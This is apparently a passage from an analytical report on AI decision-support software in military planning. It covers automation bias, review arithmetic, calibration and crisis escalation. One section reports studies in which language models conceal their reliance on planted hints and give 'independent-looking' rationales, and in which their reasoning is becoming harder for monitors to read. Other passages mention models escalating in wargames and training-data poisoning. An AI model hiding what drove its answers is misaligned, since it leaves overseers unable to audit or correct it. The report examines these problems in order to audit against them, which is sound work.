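The 702 members of the public come from an earlier sample of about 9,000 adults whom Horowitz and Kahn surveyed with the same task, so the two studies share much of their evidence. Horowitz and Kahn used the larger sample to study who changes their mind after AI advice. The predicted rate of changing one's mind was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little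 about a subject overestimate their understanding of it, while people who know more see its limits.

There is little evidence that a short course on AI might make officers more trusting of its advice than no course at all, though the worry is reasonable. The survey's main results count every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they don't show how many changes were mistakes. Only 25 of more than 9,000 people got both of the survey's quiz questions about AI fully right, so there are also few people at the top of its scale of AI background. The appendix has a more useful result, which is that among people who had done badly when practising, the share of changes that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Those with more AI experience were apparently choosing which advice to take, though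 the survey can't show how.

Researchers have so far asked serving officers about their trust in AI but have not observed it. In October 2023, Lushenko gave officers at the Army and Navy war colleges nine descriptions of a new AI system in a large war, each with different features, and asked how much they would trust it (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 for the systems that caused the most deaths. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

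These officers were not enthusiastic about AI, but the sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, puts it at nearly a hundred and says that it does not represent the American military. Lushenko also surveyed almost 500 cadets training as officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. These results seem to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, but the two surveys measured different things, and someone who says that a less accurate system is acceptable may still check its advice.

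### "The machine said it was okay"

Two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 came closer to real staff work. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game on 18 July for officers training for the staff of an army that covers a whole region. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. As soon as they permitted its use, the officers asked Donovan for a plan.

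Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into the game the players realised that it would not work, but one of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the plan had fixed the team's thinking, delayed the changes it needed and nearly lost it the game. Kahneman and Tversky's wheel of fortune had a similar effect on people's estimates. Unlike the wheel, Donovan's plan seemed authoritative, and the officers already had evidence against it when one of them defended it.

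The 1 July exercise looks more like a case of omission. Students on a course for Army strategists drafted American policy for the aftermath of a Chinese cyberattack. None of their papers considered Taiwan, and the output from Donovan, which they were also using, did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models, by design, cannot suggest possibilities for which they have no precedent. The example doesn't support such a broad claim, because a vast amount has been written about Taiwan and conflict with China. The model might well have answered correctly if somebody had asked it what the papers left out. The course's lead facilitator had also noticed students forgetting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news, so the software may not have contributed to their omission.

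Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report how often teams accepted bad plans, or whether a team without software made the same mistake. OpenAI has released much more capable models since GPT-4o, and a newer one might have accounted for the resource limits. But the officer's remark is more about how much authority the advice carried than how good it was, and a better model's advice would probably have carried more authority.

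### Patriot and Vincennes

The usual military example of automation bias is the U.S. Army's Patriot missile accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries identified two friendly aircraft as hostile and shot them down. FlightGlobal reports that a British Tornado and its crew of two were lost in March, and an American F/A-18 and its pilot on 2 April. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the battery had targeted the aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which would fit two out of eleven.

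CNAS (2017), a research institute in Washington, attributes the Patriot friendly fire incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn mention faults in the automated tracking and in the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, and an organisation that left the automated settings on by habit. According to the Army's own briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skill needed to follow everything else in the sky.

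That training made sense for missiles. SpaceNews reports that an advisory board to the defence secretary called Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". But relying on the software was dangerous for aircraft, because the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground and almost every aircraft the software could label as hostile was friendly. A crew that knew this had a strong reason to doubt such a label, but only moments to act on the doubt.

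Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes as the opposite case. In July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's recorded data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and sending a civilian identification code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought this second code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. It attributed much of the error to stress, fixation on the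 task and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide.

Aegis displayed the aircraft's height, speed and codes but did not identify it as an airliner, and the crew decided what the data meant. Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion because the officers misread correct data rather than rejecting correct advice. It better illustrates the trap described by Boyd's idea of orientation, in which people who expect an attack see one. The comparison with Patriot also shows that neither "trust the machine" nor "trust the crew" would have been a good general rule, since trusting the machine would not have saved the Tornado and trusting the crew would not have saved the airliner.

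### The arithmetic of review

Armed forces usually answer such worries by promising that a person will approve every important decision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this promise gives a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk. Her example is the launch of F/A-18s from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

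The example applies well to flying, where the computer works from physical laws and engineers can test it repeatedly, but less well to planning. CSET draws this distinction in its advice to commanders, noting that there are no comparably accurate models of what people will do. An officer who reviews a prediction about the enemy may therefore add something a computer lacks. How much the review adds depends on the share of bad recommendations the officer catches and the share of good ones the officer rejects.

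Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also reject 10 per cent of the good ones.

| | Good recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 10 |
| Rejected | 95 | 40 |

The review cuts the share of errors among accepted recommendations from 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent. It also rejects 95 good recommendations to stop 40 bad ones, or about 2.4 for each error it prevents. That loss is small compared with bombing a school, but the review may do more harm than good if an error only means that a lorry brings the wrong spare part.

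Only 40 of the 135 rejections are justified, so a reviewer who later learns the results will find that most of the objections were mistaken. The share of mistaken objections rises as the software improves. If only ten recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same review stops eight of them and rejects 99 good ones. Reviewers who see that record will probably object less often, and may then miss the few errors that remain.

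A headquarters could send the 135 rejected recommendations to a second officer. An equally accurate officer working independently would accept about 85 of the 95 good ones, but also eight of the 40 wrong ones. The headquarters would then have accepted 18 wrong recommendations in total and lost about ten good ones. This suits supply decisions better than air strikes. For strikes, it would make more sense to have the second officer check the 865 accepted recommendations, which would leave two wrong ones but reject about 85 more good ones.

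All of this assumes that reviewers can detect the errors. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors come from out-of-date records, like the one for the school at Minab, and every reviewer consults the same database. Reviewers would miss all 25, however careful they were. If they caught 20 of the other 25, 30 errors would get through instead of 10. A second officer using the same database would also miss the errors that come from out-of-date records.

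Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at two minutes each takes one officer more than 33 hours. At 20 seconds each, the time an Israeli officer described for Lavender's targets, it takes about five and a half hours, but the reviewer would be unlikely to still catch 80 per cent of the errors.

### What might help

Officers could form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend this, and it fits what psychologists know about first impressions, but the direct evidence is weak. Every participant in the West Point experiment answered first, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who don't. In the July war game, the organisers made the team wait and it still adopted the flawed plan, but it is unclear whether the officers had written down their own plan by then. People can also become anchored to their first answer, which would replace some automation bias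 with algorithm aversion. Nobody can work out 1,000 answers in advance, so the method is best kept for a few large decisions, such as where to send the reserve. For these, a staff officer could spend ten minutes writing down a choice and the reasons for it.

Training has more evidence behind it, most of it indirect. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, and the Patriot crews show that years of practice on one kind of target can leave people unprepared for another. The content of training probably matters more than its length. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to make the models fail in exercises, so that they see the limits for themselves, and to stop using the software whenever they no longer understand their own plan. They also fear that officers who rely on the software will gradually lose skill. CSET recommends examinations for people who use such systems in lethal operations,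 regular certification of their units, and an officer in each unit who records the system's flaws and the users' mistakes. These proposals are sensible, but they aren't evidence of what works. The incident records might be the most valuable part, because without them a unit can't tell whether its training has worked.

Changes to the screen don't depend on a tired officer remembering a course. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable, and some increase misplaced trust. The division's software could, for instance, prompt the officer to mark the bridging vehicle in the photograph before it offers a battery. After Vincennes, the Navy's inquiry recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending,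 so that nobody had to work it out from changing numbers. To guard against stale records, the screen could show when a person last confirmed what a building was. Developers can test such designs on two groups of officers before anybody uses them in war. The designs address known errors but do little about errors that nobody has thought of.

A headquarters could also plant errors in the software's advice, much as airport security services project images of weapons onto the X-rays of ordinary luggage. Planted errors give reviewers something to find, which should keep them alert when the software is rarely wrong, and they show what share the reviewers catch. Success at airports does not guarantee success on a staff, because a bad plan is harder to spot than a weapon in a suitcase. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including errors of omission, and other software would have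 to ensure that a false target never reached a battery.

The measurement also needs many planted errors to be precise. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. At the lower end, 22 of the 50 real errors would get through, and at the upper end only three. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to roughly 74 to 85 per cent. At two minutes each, those 200 would take reviewers nearly seven hours, which is a lot in a week of fighting but manageable in an exercise.

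## Why the reasoning is hard to audit

Tests with planted errors measure how many bad recommendations reviewers catch, but they don't show why the software makes bad recommendations. A commander who has just sent the reserve to the wrong place on the software's advice will want to know why. To find out, an auditor has to reconstruct the data, assumptions and steps behind the recommendation and test whether they justify it.

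### What an auditor needs

Suppose the division's software advises moving the reserve to the wooded bend. To audit that advice, an officer needs:

- the inputs, and where each one came from
- the version of every model and program involved
- the assumptions, for instance that the river is too deep to ford
- the steps from the inputs to the advice
- the options the software discarded
- what would have changed the answer

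The last item is probably the most useful before the reserve moves. If the advice depends on a single report, the commander can send a patrol to check that report. If removing any one report would not change the advice, there is less reason to wait.

| System | What it can supply | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Every rule that fired, with its facts and numbers | The specialist's grounds for each rule |
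| Search | The constraints, the scores and, if saved, the rejected plans | Plans the program never generated, and reasons for the weights |
| Learned model | A label and a score | The features that produced the score |
| Language model | A written explanation, sometimes with intermediate reasoning | Assurance that the text reflects what drove the answer |

Auditing a rule-based system's reasoning takes minutes. For the drone sighting that the expert system counted twice, the trace lists both reports and the rules that used them. It doesn't show that the reports share a source, but there is so little to check that the auditor can find this out with one phone call to the brigade. The auditor then deletes the second report, reruns the rules, and finds that the evidence never justified the move.

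An image model that labels an object "bridging vehicle" with a score of 0.92 has no explicit rules that an auditor could read. Its full calculation is available, but nobody can follow millions of multiplications as an argument. The auditor can still test the model by covering parts of the image with a grey patch. If the score stays at 0.92 when the patch covers the vehicle, but drops when the patch covers the muddy track beside it, the model has learned to recognise muddy tracks rather than bridging vehicles.

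A language model will generate a clear prose explanation for the same advice, perhaps that two reports confirm bridging vehicles and that the bend offers the best cover. This looks like the rule trace, but the model generates it word by word, as it did the advice, and nothing in that method ensures that the explanation accurately describes how the model arrived at the advice.

### Whether the written reasoning drove the answer

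Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification. It may need the extra text to calculate, even though the text's content doesn't match the calculation. Or the choice and order of words may carry information that a reader can't see.

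Researchers usually test for the early-answer problem by adding a hint to the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 70 per cent of the 10,276 switches, and the rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

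The reasoning acknowledged the professor's hint in 54 per cent of cases and the supposed earlier answer in only 36 per cent. Both hints have close equivalents in a headquarters, where the model's input may include the commander's remark that the enemy will surely cross at the bend, or yesterday's version of the plan. An auditor could read a careful comparison of the two crossings without learning that the remark had determined the model's choice.

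These percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75 per cent of the time in Young's test, but only 39 per cent in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, whose design Young followed. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two tests. Judging the same texts by a different method raised one model's rate from 68 to 99 per cent. Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case reasoning that left out the hint was accurate. That would matter most for the earlier-answer hint, which produced only 650 switches.

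Young also compared the intermediate reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87 per cent of the reasoning texts and 29 per cent of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the admission, but a short answer leaves out most things anyway. Either way, what an auditor can find depends on which text they get. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the internal calculation, the raw reasoning, a provider's summary of it, and the explanation on the screen, which will often be all a staff officer has. They warn that a summary can drop hesitations and corrections and make the rest seem more coherent than it was.

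*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results on whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors. An observer who would otherwise get 30 cases in 100 wrong would therefore get between 19 and 27 wrong.

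But about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The reasoning behind a military plan can have the same kind of hidden inconsistency. If the software recommends the southern crossing and gives lower casualties as the reason, an auditor can reverse the casualty estimates and run it again. *Position* (2026) describes a general form of this test, in which the auditor changes the factor given as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

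The findings of Young and of Mayne and colleagues are compatible, since an explanation can report the main factors fairly well and still omit a nudge. Faithfulness also seems to depend on how much the model needs the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, and that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of reasoning to task difficulty. A model probably needs written steps to calculate fuel for 40 convoys, but it may not need them to judge that the enemy "appears to be preparing to cross", which is the conclusion an auditor would most like to understand.

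Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning is useful only if somebody can spot the mistakes in it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge analyses of computer code, and gave it the code and the right answers. The jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. For the main model tested, it matched the human verdict 42 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. Human experts given the same material agreed with each other noticeably better. The sample is small, and newer models may do better, but a headquarters shouldn't assume that a second language model can audit the first.

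### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as its most capable model. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests under ordinary conditions in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. The second model did worse than it had with the previous model's reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Much of the gap disappeared when the reasoning was long, but it remained in a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion. On those questions, the test's intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking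 rationale". Astra's final answers did mention the influence more often than the older model's had, so the explanation a user sees isn't always less honest than the reasoning.

Other developers have reported similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, although its own tests show unfaithful reasoning becoming less common. None of the three companies publishes all five measurements that Davies and Bearman recommend, and their methods differ too much for a buyer to compare their results.

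The design of the models may make their reasoning even harder to audit. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers of calculation several times before producing the next word, so more of the reasoning is never written out. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying and extending the technique until nobody could read the reasoning at all.

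These changes will also affect armed forces, because they buy the same models as everyone else. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. A headquarters whose review procedure depends on reading a model's reasoning could lose the ability to do so when the model is upgraded.

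### Whether explanations improve decisions

The direct evidence on whether imperfect explanations help people make decisions is discouraging, though it comes from civilians doing small tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

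This fits the review that Kahn and colleagues cite, in which some explanations increased misplaced trust. Whether an explanation does so probably depends on whether the reader can check it. An officer who reads "The bend offers the best cover" has no specific evidence to check and may simply agree. "The drone image from 14.05 shows two vehicles at this grid reference" takes about as long to read, and the officer can open the image to check it. I know of no published experiment that has tested this difference on serving staff officers with real planning software.

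### What "98 per cent confident" should mean

Software often gives a confidence score instead of an explanation, or alongside one. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. If the software labels 100 vehicles with 98 per cent confidence, about 98 of the labels should be correct. Even perfectly calibrated software will, by chance, get five or more wrong in about one in twenty such batches. Fifteen wrong would be strong evidence that its scores are too high.

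An image model's score can be unreliable for unfamiliar pictures because of how it is calculated. Suppose the model knows three labels and gives a picture raw scores of 6 for bridging vehicle, 2 for lorry and 0 for tank. The usual method raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives roughly 403, 7 and 1, and then divides each result by the total. Bridging vehicle gets 403/411, or 98 per cent. The three shares always add up to 100 per cent, even if the picture shows a combine harvester. A score of 98 per cent therefore shows only that "bridging vehicle" beat the other two labels, and the picture may not resemble anything in the training data.

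Calibration can also fail when the mix of vehicles changes, even if every picture looks familiar. Suppose developers test the model on 500 bridging vehicles and 500 lorries, and it gives the high score to 490 of the bridging vehicles and 10 of the lorries. The high score is then right 98 per cent of the time. On the far bank there are 50 bridging vehicles and 5,000 lorries. At the same rates, the model gives the high score to 49 bridging vehicles and 100 lorries, so only about a third of its "98 per cent" labels are right.

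*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested how models handle unfamiliar data by progressively distorting test images. Accuracy fell and calibration got worse, even for models whose confidence scores had been reliable on the original images. Language models have a further problem, because they generate the words "98 per cent confident" in the same way as any other text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions before it was trained to follow instructions, but much less closely afterwards.

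A headquarters can recalibrate an image model by having analysts check a few hundred recent labels from the same front. It can't check a prediction that a particular river crossing has a 98 per cent chance of success in the same way, because the crossing won't be repeated often enough to measure a success rate. It can check smaller predictions that recur, such as when convoys will arrive or how much fuel a brigade will burn. A model that is badly calibrated on those deserves little trust on the crossing, but good results on convoys are little evidence that it can predict what the enemy will do.

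### A planning tradition inside the software

Some assumptions never appear in a trace because developers made them months before the run, when they chose the training data, the plan template and the scoring method.

In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who teach at Norway's staff college, argue that current AI suits one method of operational planning better than others. American and British planners commonly look for the enemy's centre of gravity, the source of strength on which everything else depends, and break it down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities until they find something to attack. This method suits AI best, in their view, because both work by sorting data, mapping networks and finding critical points. A German tradition has the commander choose the main effort as the battle develops, and a Soviet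 one applies pressure throughout the enemy's depth over a long period.

In the river example, software built on that method might identify the enemy's bridging units as the centre of gravity and recommend destroying them. Its trace could be complete and faithful, and give good reasons for choosing the bridging units over the artillery, without explaining why the software looked for a centre of gravity at all. A planner from the German tradition might have held the reserve back until the enemy committed itself. The trace would not list that option among those rejected, because the software never considered it.

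The argument is plausible, but Sookermany and Slensvik's evidence comes from teaching, not from testing software. Student teams that followed the standard procedure tended to produce similar analyses, while teams that first asked what kept the enemy fighting sometimes reached very different conclusions. They also describe a "checklist effect" that occurs without any AI, in which a staff completes every planning product without understanding the problem.

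An auditor could look for such a preference by giving the software the same mission several times, each time with instructions from a different tradition. If all the plans attack the bridging units, either the attack is a very good idea or the software is repeating the same plan in different terms. An experienced planner would have to judge which.

### Obstacles in armed forces

Classification limits who can audit the reasoning. An officer may see a target on the shared map without being cleared to see the intercepted radio message behind it, so the person best placed to doubt the advice can't check its source. Outside researchers face the same limit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had direct access to Maven, acknowledge that classification restricted their analysis of the systems now in use.

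Commercial secrecy also makes the reasoning harder to audit. A developer may keep its model's raw reasoning and design secret, partly because competitors could use them to train their own models. A headquarters could then have a complete record of the model's advice but not the raw reasoning that might explain it. Access is negotiable, though. Davies and Bearman note that developers have shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. An armed force with a large contract should be able to ask for the same access.

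Frequent updates make old advice hard to reproduce. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit much of Maven's success to engineers who worked beside its users and improved it in small steps. That is a good way to build software, but an auditor who reruns a March recommendation in June may be testing a different program. Even an unchanged language model can give a different answer and explanation each time, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

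The data may also be false. An enemy can set out decoys, transmit misleading messages or break into a database, and an audit will then correctly trace the advice to a false report. Tampering with training data is harder to find, because a model trained on altered pictures can pass every ordinary test and still label any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a lorry.

Above all, armed forces get little feedback on whether a plan was good. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that war may not provide. A delivery company learns every evening which parcels were late. A division that crosses a river learns whether it got across, but not how a crossing elsewhere would have gone, and a bad plan can succeed against a weak enemy. Suppose plans made with software succeed 60 per cent of the time and plans made without it 50 per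 cent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference reliably would require nearly 400 comparable operations of each kind. Exercises can supply some of these, but the enemy in them is artificial. Kuntz (2025) found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing the tools it needs to assess the accuracy of its AI systems, let alone predict it.

### Human reasoning is opaque too

A defender of the software can fairly reply that nobody audits a colonel's reasoning either. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.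 Models that acknowledge a planted hint 70 per cent of the time do rather well by comparison, although the hint, a professor's opinion, is easier to notice than a position on a table.

Human staffs can also give reasons that do not reflect how they reached a decision. Klein's fire commanders reconstructed their reasons afterwards, and a staff that already favours the southern crossing can choose criteria to suit it. People as well as machines would fail an audit that required a true account of how they reached their decisions.

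The reply answers the claim that unfaithful explanations alone make software unfit for a headquarters, but it doesn't show that software is as safe to rely on as a staff officer. After a few months, a commander usually knows an officer's habits, such as a tendency to overestimate enemy tanks, and those habits don't change overnight, as a model's behaviour can after an update. Officers also differ from one another, so a colleague may catch what one of them missed. If every command uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Staff procedure partly makes up for human rationalising by requiring officers to write down their assumptions and set criteria before anyone draws up the options. A headquarters can require the same of its software.

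Software also has an advantage over the colonel, who can't forget a report and decide again as if it had never arrived.

### What testing and logging can recover

To use that advantage, a headquarters has to record at least the exact inputs with their sources and times, the instructions to the model, the version and settings of each program, the options with their scores, and what the officer changed. Text takes little storage. At 3,000 characters a page, the six million pages that Maven reportedly processes each day come to about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Drone video takes far more space. Old versions of a model also have to remain available, which for a commercial model depends on the contract.

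With those records, an auditor can rerun the advice about the reserve with one thing changed at a time. Imagine 50 runs of each version:

| Input | Runs that recommend the bend |
|---|---|
| As logged | 41 |
| Without the brigade's report | 38 |
| Without the commander's remark that the enemy will cross at the bend | 17 |

The written explanation cites the drone image and the brigade's report. The runs suggest that the commander's remark influenced the output more than the brigade's report did, and that the commander has largely received his own opinion back. The brigade's report may have had little effect because the model treated it as a duplicate of the drone image, or because it gave little weight to either sighting. The auditor would have to remove both to tell these explanations apart. Five runs of each version would not be enough, because ordinary variation between runs could produce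 differences nearly as large as the effects being measured.

Auditors can test the reasoning text in a similar way. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four established methods: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording the reasoning, and replacing it with filler. If an auditor changes the bridge's capacity from 100 vehicles an hour to 10 halfway through the reasoning and the recommended timetable stays the same, the written calculation did not produce the timetable.

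The most dependable record of an agent's work is the log of its actions, because other software records each query and result. That log would show that the agent had retrieved last week's fuel figures, whatever the agent claimed in its report. The reasoning is still worth keeping, because in OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to it did substantially better than those with access only to actions and final answers.

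Reruns show how the software behaves when an input changes, but they can't reveal information that never reached it. For example, a complete log of the Minab strike could show how old the site's record was and whether anyone had asked for a comparison of satellite images, but it would not contain the analyst's 2019 note that the site had changed.

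## Machine advice in international crises

In a crisis between two states, one bad recommendation from decision-support software could help start a war that both were trying to avoid. An audit would come too late, whereas a division can rerun the advice about its reserve after a battle and correct the software before the next one. There is hardly any public evidence of how such software has affected real crises, so the debate relies on arguments about what might happen and on games in which language models play governments.

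### How advice could make a crisis worse

Software like Maven could do harm in a crisis by recommending force too readily. Two nuclear-armed neighbours might be disputing a border province, each with such software in a headquarters. If a commander asks for three options, the software might list an exercise at the border, a blockade and a strike on the other side's radars. The commander may then never consider pulling two brigades back, because the software didn't list it. A listed option may also be riskier than it looks. For example, a radar that ranks high as an air defence target may also be used to detect nuclear missiles, and the other side could mistake its loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

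In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) give a plausible reason why language models might lean toward escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to back down or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. Officials voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie admit they are very uncertain how much any of this affects a model's output.

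Software could also leave leaders less time to think. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites. They argued for several days before Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects AI to give political leaders less opportunity to intervene, but offers no data.

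Faster staff work gives leaders more time for discussion if the deadline stays the same. Suppose leaders must decide within 30 minutes and the staff needs 20 to prepare, which leaves ten for discussion. Software that cuts the preparation to five minutes gives them 25. But if the other side also speeds up and the deadline falls to 12 minutes, the leaders have only seven.

Finally, the two sides' systems could react to each other. Suppose each side has 100 aircraft on alert, and they take turns adjusting that number on the advice of their software. If the software always recommends 10 per cent more aircraft than the other side has, the number more than doubles after eight moves. If it recommends 10 per cent fewer, the number halves in seven. A small counting error can turn these reductions into increases. If each system counts a quarter of the other side's aircraft twice, as the division's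 software counted the bridging vehicles, advice to match 90 per cent of the count means matching 112.5 per cent of the real force. Eight moves would take more than a week if staffs adjusted once a day, and they might notice the pattern in that time, but the same moves could take a single shift if staffs followed hourly updates.

### How it could make a crisis safer

Better warning could calm both sides, because a government that trusts its warning system has less reason to strike first out of fear. Software that compares satellite images, rail traffic and radio signals might show that a neighbour's tanks are loading onto trains to go home, or detect a real mobilisation early enough for the governments to talk.

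Surprise attacks are so rare that even accurate warning software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and the software raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Even if it never misses an attack, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. Such software would help a staff decide where to look next, but its alarms would be a terrible basis for launching weapons.

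Software can also suggest more options short of force. A tired staff may stop at three courses of action, while a language model can draft 20 ways to respond without firing, such as a staged withdrawal or an offer of inspections. Most may be useless, but the staff needs only one that the other side would accept. Panda and Reddie suggest that models could help human players in war games think through an adversary's likely responses. A real staff could use them the same way before recommending a blockade.

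The third reason for hope is that software doesn't get tired, while people make mistakes under fatigue and stress. The officers on the Vincennes misread correct data during a fight, and the crews in DASH-3 forgot parts of their briefing under pressure. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, reports that supporters expect the software to reduce commanders' mental burden and improve their situational awareness. Both effects are likely in routine work. In a crisis, these benefits have to be weighed against new errors, including officers accepting bad advice because they trust the software.

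### The first experiments

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models recommend force too readily, because that is the easiest question to turn into a game. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in 14-turn games, with one model playing all eight invented countries in each game. Games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each model played each opening ten times. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. In some games, countries built up arms against each other, and in a few they used nuclear weapons.

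Those games had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate teams of such experts. Models and experts broadly agreed, but the models' choices could be more aggressive and shifted with changes to the scenario. Some changes that should have mattered, such as describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, had no significant effect.

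Both studies used models that developers have since replaced several times, so the studies' rates are out of date. Their designs are still useful, especially the comparison with experts, which later studies have mostly left out.

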